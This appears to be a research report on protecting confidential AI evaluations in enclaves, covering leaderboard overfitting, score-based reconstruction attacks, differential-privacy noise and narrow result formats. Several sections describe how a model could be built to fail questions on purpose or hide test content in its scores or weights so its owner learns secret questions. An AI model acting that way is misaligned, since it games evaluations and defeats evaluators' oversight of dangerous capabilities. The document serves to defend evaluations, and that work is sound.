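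Allouah and Duchi proved that the number of models that can take the lead in some ranking one after another, each by a fixed margin, can grow exponentially with the number of criteria. About log *k* criteria are therefore enough for each of *k* submissions to lead under some weighting, and the owner learns something new from each lead.

They then asked how many items a test needs to keep its published best scores accurate, whatever the owner submits and however users weight the criteria. It needs on the order of log *k* items when the number of criteria is fixed, but on the order of √*k* once the number of criteria reaches a constant multiple of log *k*. If submissions increase from 1,000 to a million, log *k* doubles, while √*k* becomes about 32 times as large. The √*k* requirement remains even if the test publishes only the winner under each weighting, without scores. These results describe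 the worst case and leave the constants unspecified, so they don't determine how many items a particular test should have.

Allouah and Duchi also ran their attack on archived results from four public language-model benchmarks, which let them score submissions without running the models. They chose two real models with complementary strengths and created thousands of routers, each using a fixed random rule to decide which model answers each question. They submitted these routers, then combined the promising rules by majority vote into a final router.

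The experiment compared two kinds of feedback. With overall feedback, the attacker saw a score only when a router set a record for the overall result. With task-level feedback, the attacker saw a router's result on every task unless an earlier submission had done at least as well on all tasks and better on at least one. The table gives the results over 250 trials for each benchmark, with task-level feedback listed first.

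| Benchmark | Tasks or categories | Reused items | Submissions | Score gap (points) | False winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 1,064 | 32,768 | 6.4 / 3.9 | 93% / 56% |
| LiveBench | 6 | 204 | 2,048 | 10.5 / 7.2 | 88% / 76% |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 2,721 | 32,768 | 4.6 / 2.0 | 99% / 1% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 | 1,278 | 32,768 | 11.9 / 3.5 | 100% / 61% |

The score gap is the largest difference during a trial between the published best score and the best score on separate, unused items. The gap was at or below the figure shown in 90% of trials. A false winner is a final router that ranks first against the real models on the reused items but not on the unused ones. No final router ranked first on the unused items in any trial.

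Task-level feedback helped the attacker because it covered many more routers. On HELM Capabilities, the attacker received results for about 1,018 random routers per trial, compared with about two under overall feedback. Requiring an improvement of more than half a point reduced the share of false winners there to 67% and 8%. Larger margins reduced it further but began to hide real improvements.

The attack would suit an enclave well because the random rules don't require seeing the questions. However, the attacker chose its two models using other items from the same benchmark, while a model owner might have to rely on similar public questions. An evaluator is also unlikely to accept 32,768 submissions. The LiveBench result is more relevant to confidential tests, since 204 items and 2,048 submissions were enough to produce a false winner in most trials, even with overall feedback. The share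 of false winners rose quickly with the first submissions and then levelled off.

### What has happened in practice

The ARC Prize, a contest in solving visual puzzles, resembles an evaluation in an enclave because entrants submit programs to solve tasks they never see. Its private test had 100 tasks and had not changed since 2019. ARC Prize (2024) acknowledged "some risk of overfitting" from about 10,000 submission attempts when it announced its 2024 winners. A score on 100 tasks carries at most 6.7 bits, so 10,000 scores could carry up to about 67,000 bits.

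Nobody knows how much of that information entrants used. The simple voting attack would fail because each answer is a grid of coloured squares that nobody could guess at random. Entrants could still have kept the programs that happened to suit those 100 tasks. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best private score rose from 33% to 55.5% during 2024, but new methods also contributed. Comparing scores on the private set with scores on the contest's other sets can't settle the question because the sets may differ in difficulty.

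The organisers have since changed the test. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes one set of 120 tasks for scores during the contest and another 120 for the final ranking. An entrant who overfits to the first set gains nothing on the second. The organisers also found signs that models had learned the style of the puzzles from public examples. Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's usual colour code in its reasoning, although the prompt had not mentioned it. A high score on a hidden test can therefore be misleading even if earlier scores revealed nothing about its tasks.

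Ordinary contests provide more reassuring evidence. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) reported that Kaggle's public scores frequently showed significant overfitting, but a larger study found little evidence of substantial overfitting. That study, *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019) by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, compared public rankings with final rankings on unused items in more than 100 Kaggle contests.

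The pattern is similar in image recognition, where researchers collected new test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two benchmarks that the field had reused for years. Accuracy fell by 3–15% on CIFAR-10 and 11–14% on ImageNet, but *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) attributes most of the drop to differences between the old and new images. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) also points out that the ImageNet models ranked in nearly the same order on the new images.

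Blum and Hardt suggested that honest reuse does so little damage partly because developers who check only whether a new model clearly beats their previous best are in effect following the Ladder, even when they can see every score. ImageNet's many object classes also help. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) cites theoretical work showing that overfitting through reuse is harder when there are many classes.

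This evidence applies only partly to a confidential evaluation. ImageNet's test set has 50,000 images, while a dangerous-capability test may have 200 items. Most contestants were also trying to build better models, and Kaggle checked the final ranking on unused data, so an inflated public score did not help them. A model owner whose product launch or treaty compliance depends on the reused test itself has a much stronger reason to attack it. The contest results do suggest that reuse will do little harm when an honest owner submits a few versions and receives one overall score for each.

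## Models built to carry test questions out

The voting attack raises a model's score without revealing anything about the questions to its owner. An owner that wants the questions themselves could supply a model whose behaviour depends on their content. Suppose a model answers questions about viruses correctly and all others wrongly. If it gets 37 of 200 questions right, the owner learns that 37 are about viruses. In general, if a model answers correctly only when a question has some property, its score counts the questions with that property. The owner is hiding a message in a permitted output, as the dishonest program in Lampson's example does with its bill.

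The score of a model that tries its best on every question also reveals how many items cover each topic, but more roughly. If the owner knows that its model gets 90% of biology questions and 30% of chemistry questions right, a score of 66% on a test of both subjects suggests that about 60% of the items are biology. On 200 items, chance gives this estimate a standard error of about 4 percentage points. A model that fails some questions on purpose can make the count more exact, but it can't choose to get questions right when they are beyond its ability, so on a hard test the count will miss some items. On a test of whether a model refuses harmful requests, the model can easily produce either outcome.

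The enclave offers no protection against a model built to carry test questions out. As *Chiron* (2018) points out, an enclave protects trusted code from an untrusted machine. In an evaluation, the untrusted part is the model, which has to read the questions to answer them.

### What one run can carry

How much a run leaks to the owner depends on which outputs the owner sees. A count like the one above usually carries less than the maximum of 7.7 bits for a score on 200 items. If each item has an even chance of having the property, the count nearly always falls between 86 and 114 and carries about 4.9 bits.

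The transcript is by far the largest output, but it normally goes to the evaluator, who already knows the questions. If the model's owner gets a copy of the answers, perhaps to check the grading, it can probably read the questions too. Deleting the prompts first doesn't prevent this, because models often repeat a question while answering it.

It is difficult for an evaluator to tell the model's owner nothing if the result has consequences, since a regulator that blocks or clears a model reveals its verdict. Some systems publish results by design, such as the platform that Rajore and colleagues built, which sends them to a public leaderboard.

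A model that retains information between items during a run can make its total score depend on any part of the test, including the exact wording of one question. If the enclave erases the model's memory after every item, each right-or-wrong item adds either 0 or 1 to the score, whatever the model does with the others. One run can then reveal at most 1 bit about any single question, assuming the questions are unrelated to one another.

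The table shows the minimum number of runs needed to leak either the list of ten topics from a catalogue of 1,000, which takes 78 bits, or one question, which takes about 1,000 bits after compression. A real attack would need more runs.

| What the owner receives | Most bits per run | Runs for the topic list | Runs for one question, memory kept | Runs for one question, memory erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
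| Verdict | 1 | 78 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Overall score | 7.7 | 11 | 131 | 1,000 |
| Ten topic scores | 44 | 2 | 23 | 1,000 |
| A mark for every item | 200 | 1 | 5 | 1,000 |
| All the answers | 1.7 million | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An owner that gets one score from one run can therefore learn only a few simple facts, such as whether the test covers a particular pathogen. As in the earlier topic list example, a few such facts may be all the owner needs.

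### Rebuilding a hidden list from counts

The answers to many counting questions can together reveal a whole dataset, even if each answer is slightly inaccurate. In 2003 the computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved this for a database in which each record has a known part, such as a person's age and address, and one secret bit, such as whether that person has a disease. The attacker can ask how many people with certain known characteristics have the disease, but can't ask about anyone by name. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) explains two versions of the result.

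In the first version, the attacker asks about every group of the *n* records. If each answer is wrong by at most α*n*, the attacker can recover all but 4α*n* of the secret bits by finding any set of secrets that fits all the answers.

For example, suppose there are 200 records, each answer is off by at most 10, and a guess fits every answer but is wrong about more than 40 people. The guess must then be wrong in the same direction about more than 20 of them, for instance by marking them as healthy when they are ill. The attacker asked about every group, including this one. The group contains more than 20 ill people and the guess implies 0, so the two counts cannot both be within 10 of the reported answer. Any guess that fits every answer must therefore be right about at least 160 people.

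Nobody could carry out this attack, because 200 records have 2²⁰⁰ possible groups. The second version needs only a number of queries proportional to *n*, each about a random group. It recovers all but on the order of α²*n*² of the secrets, so it works only if the error α*n* is well below √*n*. Counts for different random groups typically differ by on the order of √*n*, and larger errors hide those differences. An attacker can still recover the data efficiently even if only three quarters of the answers have errors well below √*n*.

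Attacks of this kind have worked on real systems. Some of the same researchers reconstructed data from Diffix, a commercial database system designed to prevent such reconstruction. The US Census Bureau demonstrated an attack in 2018, which led it to adopt differential privacy, a formal way of limiting leakage by adding noise, for the 2020 census.

In an evaluation, the owner doesn't know the questions, so it needs a list of candidates. Each secret bit then records whether a candidate is in the test. Suppose the evaluator has chosen 200 questions from a published bank of 400. The owner submits models that each succeed on a different random half of the bank, so each score is the number of chosen questions in that half. The theorem requires on the order of 400 runs, but doesn't specify the constant. Identifying the chosen questions takes about 395 bits of information, so even a perfect attack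 would need at least 52 scores.

For the attack to work, errors in the score would have to be well below 20 items, or 10 percentage points. Rounding the score to the nearest per cent changes the count by at most one item, which is far too little to stop the attack.

This attack can't recover questions that the evaluator wrote and never published, because they aren't on any list the model's owner could use. It can still recover their topics. With a catalogue of 1,000 topics, a capable model and exact scores, the owner could count the questions on every topic in 1,000 runs, one for each topic. Testing well-chosen groups of topics together would take fewer runs.

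Nobody seems to have published a full demonstration of a model that leaks an evaluator's questions from inside an enclave. The theorem shows that the scores can carry the information, but a working attack would also need a model that reliably recognises candidate questions and an evaluator that accepts hundreds of versions of it. A single model that checks one or two guesses about the test is a more realistic danger, since it needs only one run and looks like an ordinary submission.

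### Questions hidden in returned weights

*Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* (Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov, 2017) demonstrated a related leak in model training, caused by a dishonest supplier of training code. A client runs the code on private data in isolation, and the platform erases everything except the finished model. However, the code has stored some of the data in the model's weights, and the supplier can read it out if it later obtains the model. One text classifier carried 70% of its 10,000 training documents this way with no loss of accuracy.

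The supplier doesn't need the weights. The researchers also built a model that classified faces by gender, and they reconstructed 17 complete training images only by querying it, although each answer revealed only one bit.

A model's weights can store far more data than a test contains. *High-Capacity Robust Medical Image Exfiltration via Neural Network Weight Replacement* (2026) examines platforms that let researchers export trained models but not the medical images used in training. It notes that watermarking, which hides an identifying mark in a model, can store only a few thousand bits. That is far too little for a medical image but enough for several compressed test questions of about 1,000 bits each. A model with 100 billion weights and one spare bit in each could hold about 500,000 copies of a 200-question test.

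According to *DLBOX* (Hur, Kim and colleagues, 2025), no system can completely prevent such leaks if the developer gets the trained model back, because a useful model has to retain some information about its training data. The paper's enclave system therefore checks the training procedure and releases a model only if the code prepared all records in the same way, calculated the error on each by the same formula and used all of them to update the weights. These rules blocked known methods of storing data in a model and slowed training by about 4% on average.

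A simpler defence is to destroy the enclave's copy of the model after the test. The weights can carry questions out only if they change inside the enclave and the changed copy leaves it. An ordinary test doesn't change them. An evaluator might train the model briefly inside the enclave to bring out hidden abilities, but the owner already has the original weights, so they lose almost nothing when the changed ones are destroyed. Nobody should be able to query the changed copy after the test either, since Song and colleagues extracted their face images through answers alone.

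### What the other defences prevent

The evaluator can require the owner to freeze its model in advance by registering a hash of the weights. *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) proposes a contest with this rule. Each entrant submits one frozen model before the organisers reveal the tasks or even the types of task, and the organisers publish everything afterwards. After publication there are no secret questions left to steal, but an evaluator can't publish questions about weapons.

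A registered hash stops the owner from changing its model in response to earlier results. It doesn't reveal what the model does, so a model built to count virus questions would pass the check. It also doesn't prevent reconstruction from counts, because the owner can choose all the random groups before the first run.

The limit of one entry is more useful. Cruz and Aji cite a finding that providers tested up to 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots, before releasing one. On a 200-item test, 27 scores could carry up to 207 bits, more than twice the number needed to encode the topic list.

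The evaluator also has to limit how often it runs the same model. Hunt, Zhu and colleagues (2016) describe *Ryoan*, a system that confines untrusted programs inside enclaves. They warn that a program that can draw random numbers can leak a different random piece of its input each time it runs, until it has leaked everything. They were concerned with leaks through running time, but a score can leak the pieces just as well. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so rerunning the same model can leak another piece of the test questions. Cruz and Aji would either remove the randomness or fix the number of runs beforehand.

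Another defence is to check that the tested model is the one the public uses. *Attestable Audits* proposes publishing signed test results in a registry, so that users can verify they are using the model that passed. An owner would probably not want to deploy a model that fails every question not about viruses, because it would be useless as a product.

This check is weakest for dangerous-capability tests. Few customers ask how to grow a pathogen, so a model that fails on a narrow set of such questions loses little commercial value, and its refusals may look like a safety feature. The text classifier that carried its training documents also passed ordinary accuracy checks. An evaluator testing a model before its release has no public version to compare it with.

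Erasing the model's memory between items limits what each run can reveal about any one question. Hunt and colleagues let a program read each input once, then delete everything it has changed. They also pad its output to a fixed length. Current hardware makes this erasure difficult for large models. According to *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025), Nvidia's H100 and H200 processors have no mechanism that guarantees it, so operators have to rely on burdensome measures such as switching the machine off and on again. The 2026 pilot with Google DeepMind ran on an H100. Trask and colleagues describe shutting down the enclave at the end of an evaluation but do not mention resetting it between prompts.

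Software can do the resetting if the evaluator can check the code that runs the model. The owner may want to keep parts of that code secret, and Trask and colleagues propose a way to allow this. Almost any model is built from basic operations, such as addition and multiplication, that public software libraries provide. The enclave can hide the owner's code from the evaluator while guaranteeing that the hidden parts call only functions on an approved list. If none of those functions can send data over a network or write it somewhere it could get out, the hidden code can't do so either.

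In the pilot, the parties could not inspect all of the code or restrict it to approved functions, because Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite depends on some of Google's proprietary functions and replacing them all with public ones would have taken too much engineering work. The team told AVERI, the evaluator, about the problem, and AVERI accepted the arrangement. Nothing in the published account suggests that any prompts leaked, but AVERI had to partly trust Google about the unchecked code.

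Other evaluations of proprietary models probably have the same difficulty. Shumailov and colleagues consider complete verification impractical or even impossible unless the model and the software around it are open. Their design also assumes that someone has already checked the model for hidden behaviour, which an evaluator can't do thoroughly without access to the weights.

Even a complete check of the code would not stop a model from leaking information through its score. Restricting the code to approved functions blocks only the other ways out of the enclave. The same multiplications can produce an honest answer or a deliberate mistake, depending on the weights, and the evaluator has agreed to release the score in either case.

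## Adding noise to scores from small test sets

To limit leaks through the score, the evaluator has to change the score itself, for example by adding a random number before releasing it. Differential privacy is a standard for deciding how large that number has to be. The Harvard Privacy Tools Project's *Differential Privacy* traces the definition to a 2006 paper by Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith, which followed Dinur and Nissim's work on reconstructing data from counts.

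The noise protects the test from the model owner and the public. The evaluator already knows the questions and can safely see the exact score. But any decision the owner will see has to be based only on the noisy score, or it will leak information the noise was meant to hide.

### The definition

Take two test sets, S and S′, that are identical except that one item in S has been replaced in S′. *How to Use Heuristics for Differential Privacy* (2018) states the definition for data of this kind. A way of releasing results is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results,

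probability of a result in the set, using S ≤ e^ε × probability of a result in the set, using S′.

The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget. At ε = 0 the result would not depend on the test, and at ε = 1 the factor is about 2.7.

Suppose the owner knows 99 of the 100 items and thinks the last one is equally likely to be either of two questions. At ε = 1, no released score can make the owner more than 73% sure which question it is. At ε = 5, the limit is 99.3%, so the noise gives hardly any protection.

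### How much noise a mean score needs

On a test of *n* right-or-wrong items, replacing one item changes the number of right answers by at most one, so the score changes by at most 1/*n*. This maximum change is the score's sensitivity.

The usual choice of noise comes from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. Its density at *z* is proportional to exp(−|*z*|/*b*), where *b* is the scale, and its standard deviation is √2 × *b*. The Laplace mechanism sets the scale to the sensitivity divided by ε:

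*b* = 1/(*n*ε).

To see why this is enough, compare how likely the same released score is under the two test sets. Their exact scores differ by at most 1/*n*, so the ratio of the two densities is at most

exp((1/*n*)/*b*) = exp((1/*n*) × *n*ε) = e^ε,

as the definition requires.

On a test of 100 items, about the size of the UK institute's set of 101 microbiology questions, noise with ε = 1 has a scale of one percentage point and a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If a model answers 17 items correctly and its true accuracy is 17%, its score has a sampling error of √(0.17 × 0.83/100), or about 3.8 points, even without the noise. The noise raises the total error only to about 4.0 points.

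If the evaluator raises an alarm at 20%, the noise has to add at least 3 points to trigger it for this model, which happens with probability ½e⁻³, or about 2.5%. The noise is equally likely to move a model that measures 23% below the threshold. Adding noise to a single release therefore reduces the alarm's accuracy very little.

### When one item can move the whole score

This calculation assumes that the model handles each item separately. A model that remembers earlier items can look for one particular question, then answer everything correctly if it finds the question and everything wrongly if it doesn't. The sensitivity is then 1 instead of 1/100. At ε = 1, the noise would need a scale of 100 percentage points, which would make the score useless.

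*Benchmarking Fraud Detectors on Private Graph Data* (Goldberg, Fanti and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this attack on a simulation of a real benchmark. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition software on private collections of mugshots and visa photographs. An attacker who wants to know if Bob is in the collection submits a program that first searches for Bob's face. If the program finds him, it runs a good recognition algorithm on the actual test, and otherwise it runs a bad one, so a high score means that Bob is in the collection. The researchers used public photographs of celebrities in place of NIST's data and identified 98 of 100 people in the collection, with no false matches. They told NIST, which took steps to make the attack harder.

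One remedy is to divide the items into groups, give each group to a freshly started copy of the model, and average the group scores. With *k* equal groups, one item can affect only one of the *k* scores, so the sensitivity is 1/*k*. At ε = 1, ten groups of ten items would need noise with a scale of 10 points. Restarting the model for every item brings the scale back to one point, but this requires erasing the model's memory between items, which is difficult to guarantee on current hardware.

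Tests for AI agents are harder to protect because a single task can take hours and a test may contain only a few. With ten tasks, the noise scale is 10 points even if the enclave resets the model for each one. A test that consists of one long simulated cyberattack has a sensitivity of 1, so any noise large enough to protect it would make the score useless.

### Twenty releases from one budget

Noise gives less protection each time the evaluator releases another score. An owner that submits the same model 20 times can average the 20 noisy scores, which reduces the standard deviation of the noise from 1.4 points to about 0.3. Exact scores on this test are whole percentages, so rounding the average to the nearest whole percentage usually gives the exact score.

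The simplest accounting rule is to add up the budgets. Twenty releases at ε = 1 use a total of 20. To keep the total at 1, each release can use only 0.05, which raises the scale of the noise to 20 points and its standard deviation to about 28. The noise then pushes a measured 17% over the 20% threshold with probability ½e^(−3/20), or about 43%, so using the noisy score to tell which side of the threshold the model is on is little better than guessing. About one in five of these scores would be negative. The evaluator can change negative scores to zero without weakening the guarantee, since that step doesn't use the test again.

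Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, proves that for Laplace noise under the strict definition, no rule can improve on simple addition in general and so allow less noise. The worst case is an item that changes all 20 scores in the same direction. But the full loss of privacy occurs only if all 20 random draws also fall on the same side, which has a probability of about one in a million.

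A relaxed definition ignores such rare events. It adds a small number δ (delta) to the right-hand side of the inequality, so that, roughly speaking, the guarantee may fail with probability δ. If each of *k* releases has a budget of ε₀, the total is then at most

½*k*ε₀² + ε₀√(2*k* ln(1/δ)).

For large *k* and small ε₀, this grows with the square root of the number of releases. Twenty releases are too few to benefit much. With a total budget of 1, the formula allows less noise than simple addition only if δ is above about 0.00007.

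Gaussian noise, which follows the normal bell curve, can have a smaller standard deviation. Using Steinke's exact formula, the 20 scores need a standard deviation of about 17 points at δ = 0.00001, compared with 28 for Laplace noise. The error at the threshold is still about 43%. Laplace noise has more extreme values but also more values close to zero, so the two kinds exceed 3 points almost equally often here.

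The improvement matters for large tests, but few evaluators have as many as 10,000 expert questions about pathogens. For 400 releases on a test of that size, simple addition gives a standard deviation of 5.7 points, while Gaussian noise gives 0.75.

An evaluator with a larger bank of questions could also draw a new secret sample for every run. *On Differentially Private Sampling from Gaussian and Product Distributions* (2023) gives the rule for drawing *n* items from a bank of *N*:

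ε′ = ln(1 + (*n*/*N*)(e^ε − 1)).

If the evaluator draws 100 items at random from a bank of 1,000, a release at ε = 1 uses only 0.16 of the budget for any item in the bank. With a total budget of 1, twenty such releases would each need about 3.4 points of noise. Using all 1,000 items every time would require only 2.8 points, so random draws save computing time but make the scores noisier.

### Releasing only alarms

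The evaluator may not need to tell the owner a score at all. It could say only whether each model is above or below the alarm threshold, using the sparse vector technique. According to *On Differentially Private Mechanisms for Linear Regression* (2026), Dwork and colleagues introduced the technique in 2009 and several others improved it. *The Sparse Vector Technique, Revisited* (2020) describes its core:

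1. Add noise to the threshold and keep the result secret.
2. Add fresh noise to the score of each new model.
3. If the noisy score is below the noisy threshold, report "below" and wait for the next model.
4. Otherwise, report "above" and stop.

The whole sequence uses one budget of ε, no matter how many models score below the threshold. To continue after an alarm, the evaluator has to start again with new noise and use more of its budget. The technique therefore uses the least budget when alarms are rare. The evaluator also has to keep the noisy threshold from one submission to the next, so an enclave that deletes everything after each run would need to save the threshold in encrypted form.

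In the standard version, the noise has a scale of 2/(*n*ε) for the threshold and 4/(*n*ε) for each score. On the 100-item test at ε = 1, these scales are 2 and 4 points. The table compares the methods for 20 models that all score exactly 17%, with a 20% threshold and a total budget of 1. Gaussian noise uses δ = 0.00001.

| Method | False alarm for one model, 100 items | At least one in 20 models, 100 items | False alarm for one model, 1,000 items | At least one in 20 models, 1,000 items |
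|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace noise, simple addition | 43% | Over 99% | 11% | 91% |
| Gaussian noise | 43% | Over 99% | 3.6% | 52% |
| Sparse vector technique | 28% | 96% | 0.04% | Under 1% |

The sparse vector technique almost eliminates the risk of a false alarm on 1,000 items, but a false alarm remains nearly certain on 100 items. Its advantage over releasing every noisy answer grows with the number of models. *A program logic for union bounds* (2016) notes that the error grows linearly with the number of queries if the evaluator releases every noisy answer, but only logarithmically with the sparse vector technique.

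Another way to conserve the budget is to release only the name of the highest-scoring model. Goldberg and colleagues describe a method that does this after adding noise to every score. It uses the budget once, regardless of how many models are compared. An owner with 20 versions of a model would learn which one the evaluator considers most capable, but not whether that version is dangerous.

Noise also makes it harder to inflate a score by repeated submission. Hardt's noisy leaderboard, the Shaky Ladder, uses the sparse vector technique, so its privacy loss grows with the square root of the number of submissions that set a new record, not the total number of submissions. However, the theorem that converts this privacy guarantee into an accuracy guarantee is very weak for small tests. It guarantees that a score is within 10 points of a model's true accuracy only if the test has at least 90,000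 items.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee covers one item at a time. *Advances in Differential Privacy and Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2024) describes a property called group privacy, which makes the budget for a group of *k* items *k* times as large. If ten of the 100 items concern one topic, a budget of 1 for each item becomes 10 for the topic, and the factor in the definition rises from 2.7 to about 22,000.

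For example, the model built to count virus questions scores 10% if the test has ten such questions and 0% if it has none. If the added noise has a scale of one percentage point, the model's owner can tell which is the case by checking whether the released score is above 5%, and will be wrong about once in 300 tries.

An evaluator could protect the whole topic at ε = 1 by giving each item a budget of 0.1. The noise would then have a standard deviation of 14 points, and a single measured score of 17% would cross the threshold 37% of the time. Reporting a separate score for each of ten topics at ε = 1 also requires 14 points of noise per score, because each score averages just ten answers, and this protects only single items. The evaluator doesn't have to split the budget between topics as long as their sizes are public, since each item affects only one topic's score.

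The noise also does not hide what the test is about. If all 100 questions concern virology, replacing one with another virology question leaves the subject unchanged, and a score that hid the subject would have to be almost independent of the test. A list of topics is probably enough to train a model to fail on purpose, so differential privacy best protects the least useful part of the secret, the individual questions.

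This noise does not protect the model's own secrets. Replacing the model, unlike replacing a test item, can change the score from 0% to 100%, so hiding which model took the test would need a noise scale of 100 points at ε = 1, which would make the score useless. If the evaluator also receives the model's answers, it can still learn from those answers regardless of the noise in the score.

### Results from fraud detection and audits

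Goldberg and colleagues also tried to release useful benchmark results under differential privacy. They compared ten fraud detectors on four networks, including Yelp reviewers and Bitcoin transactions, each with about 2,500 to 12,000 members. Many detectors classify people by their links to others. Changing one member's links can therefore change how the detector classifies everyone, so the sensitivity can be as high as 1. A fixed model that processes each record separately would not have this problem.

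The researchers tried splitting each network into parts and averaging the scores. This needed less noise, but cutting links between the parts distorted the results, often badly, even with only five parts. Splitting did work well for the Bitcoin network at ε = 5, probably because that network has very few links to cut. The researchers also tried making an artificial copy of the real network. An evaluator can test on such a copy any number of times without using more of the budget. But at ε = 5, copying every link introduced between 1.8 and 2 errors for each real link. A much simpler copy, which recorded only how densely honest and fraudulent members were connected, did best among the artificial networks but lost much of the structure the detectors needed. Goldberg and colleagues concluded that current methods do not give useful results on such data.

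Audits of decision-making algorithms are a more encouraging case. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated auditors who checked two models for racial disparities. One model predicted whether people released from prison would reoffend, and the other predicted who had public health insurance. The auditors received only counts of right and wrong predictions for each racial group, with Laplace noise added.

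A budget of about ε = 0.5 was enough to make wrong conclusions unlikely with 1,000 records, and 0.05 was enough with more than 5,000. The estimates could still be imprecise. In one test with 1,000 records and ε = 0.5, only 41% of the estimates fell within the full audit's plausible range, although much of this was probably due to the small sample itself. With all 7,750 records in that audit and the same budget, every estimate fell within the range.

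The noise in a mean score depends only on the product of the number of items and ε. That product was about 500 for the smaller audit and 250 for the larger one, compared with 100 in the example of 100 items and ε = 1. A 100-item test would need an ε between 2.5 and 5 to match the noise in the audits. This is a rough guide, because the auditors compared two groups, while an evaluator compares one score with a threshold.

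Artificial data did much worse in the audits too. Data from PrivBayes, a generator designed to satisfy differential privacy, made the models appear to treat both groups equally whether or not they did. An artificial set of dangerous-capability questions would probably have a similar problem, since the generator would have only about a hundred real questions to imitate.

Auditors have used noisy results outside simulations. Zaccour and colleagues cite Chen and colleagues, who evaluated recommendation systems through a tool that returned only differentially private totals. None of these studies tested for dangerous capabilities. The audits are the closest guide to how noise would affect scores on such tests, but their smallest samples were about ten times the size of many dangerous-capability tests.

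### Who draws the noise

Noise protects the test only if the model owner doesn't know its value and so can't subtract it. The owner therefore can't generate it. The evaluator could generate it without endangering its own questions, but a dishonest evaluator could choose a number that pushes a rival's model over the threshold. The owner would have trouble proving this, because honest noise also adds 3 points or more on the 100-item test once in 40 releases.

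The natural solution is for the enclave to generate the noise, using code that both parties have approved. Both parties then have to trust the enclave's source of random numbers, which the chip's maker or the machine's operator might be able to predict. To reduce this risk, each party can supply a secret random number and register its hash before the run. The program combines the two numbers and uses the result to generate the noise. As long as one party chose its number at random and keeps it secret, the other cannot predict or control the noise. The evaluator must never reveal its number, even to settle a dispute, because the owner could then calculate the noise and recover the exact score.

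Reading the code may not be enough to find a mistake in it. For example, *On the Privacy Properties of Variants on the Sparse Vector Technique* (2015) describes a version that adds only half the standard noise to each score. In an evaluation, replacing one item can normally raise some models' scores and lower others'. In that case, if the stated privacy budget is 1, the usual proof guarantees only a weaker budget of 1.5, though the released answers would look much the same.

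Machine-checked proofs can catch such errors. *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy* (2024) presents SampCert, a set of privacy proofs written in the proof-checking language Lean, including one for the sparse vector technique. That proof covers only queries that are all fixed in advance. A model owner can choose each new version after seeing the last answer, so the parties would also need a proof for adaptive queries. They would also have to check the rest of the software, since a single log entry with the exact score would make the noise useless.

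## Result formats that reveal as little as possible

Adding noise makes a score less exact, while a narrower result format withholds part of it. The table compares six formats for the earlier example of 200 right-or-wrong items with 500-token answers. In the last two rows, the owner's column applies only if the owner gets a copy.

| Format | Most bits | What the model owner can infer | What the evaluator can infer | What nobody can check from it |
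|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no verdict | 1 | Which side of the threshold its model is on | The same | How close the result was, or whether the scoring worked |
| One of four bands | 2 | Roughly how far its model is from the threshold | The rough level of ability | Changes within a band |
| Score rounded to 5 points | 4.4 | How hard the test is for its model | Ability to within about 2.5 points | Small changes, or which subjects caused them |
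| Ten topic scores | 44 | How hard each topic is for its model | The model's strengths and weaknesses | Whether the grading of any answer was right |
| Ten selected answers | About 83,000 | Probably most of those ten questions | How the model works through them | The grading of the other 190 answers |
| Full transcripts | About 1.7 million for the answers | Nearly the whole test | Everything the model did in the test | Abilities the model didn't show |

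The labels in a set of results can reveal more than the scores. If the results name each of the test's ten topics, the model's owner learns the whole topic list. The evaluator can instead number the topics and keep the key private.

If the results include selected answers, the safest way to choose them is at random inside the enclave. An evaluator that wrote its own selection rule could pick the answers most useful for copying the model. If the model could influence the draw, the choice of ten items out of 200 could carry another 54 bits to a model owner that sees the item numbers.

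Even a full transcript shows only a model's behaviour. Tlaie and Farrell compare most external testing to asking a machine whether it is safe, and they want evaluators to have access to the model's internal workings to look for backdoors and hidden abilities.

Coarse formats hide less than their size suggests when a model scores close to a boundary. On this test, 44 right answers round to 20% and 45 round to 25%, so an owner that tunes its model to score at that boundary can see the effect of a single answer. A verdict also reveals this when the model scores at the threshold.

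### Yes-or-no results in agreements between states

Baker and colleagues describe a range of possible outputs for tests of whether a state is complying with an AI agreement, from a single yes/no result to unlimited intermediate results. Between these, auditors could receive a fixed amount of information beyond the yes or no, for instance to identify which parts of the state's declaration need a closer look.

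A "pass" or "fail" result suits tests that the inspected state can't read in advance, because it leaves little room for extracting anything else. Baker and colleagues add that the approved program could let a test run the model without letting it read individual weights. This restriction is needed because even one bit can answer any yes-or-no question about the model. A dishonest test could, for example, return "fail" if the model has more than 100 layers.

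A yes-or-no result is also useful only if the test is good. Scher and Thiergart warn that many important properties of AI systems may remain impossible to verify, even with the right model in a secure enclave, because the science of evaluation is still immature.

### How inspectors could check a warhead without seeing it

Nuclear arms control has a similar problem. If a treaty requires a state to dismantle warheads, inspectors have to confirm that each object is a real warhead, while the state has to keep the design secret. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian, 2018) describes the older solution, an information barrier. Instruments measure a few attributes, such as the object's mass of plutonium, and electronics or software hide the readings and display only pass or fail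 for each attribute.

It is extremely hard to prove that such a barrier has no hidden functions. An inspector could use a hidden function to steal the readings, or a host could use one to fake a pass. The list of attributes may also be secret, since it has to describe real warheads. A fake warhead might still match every attribute on the list.

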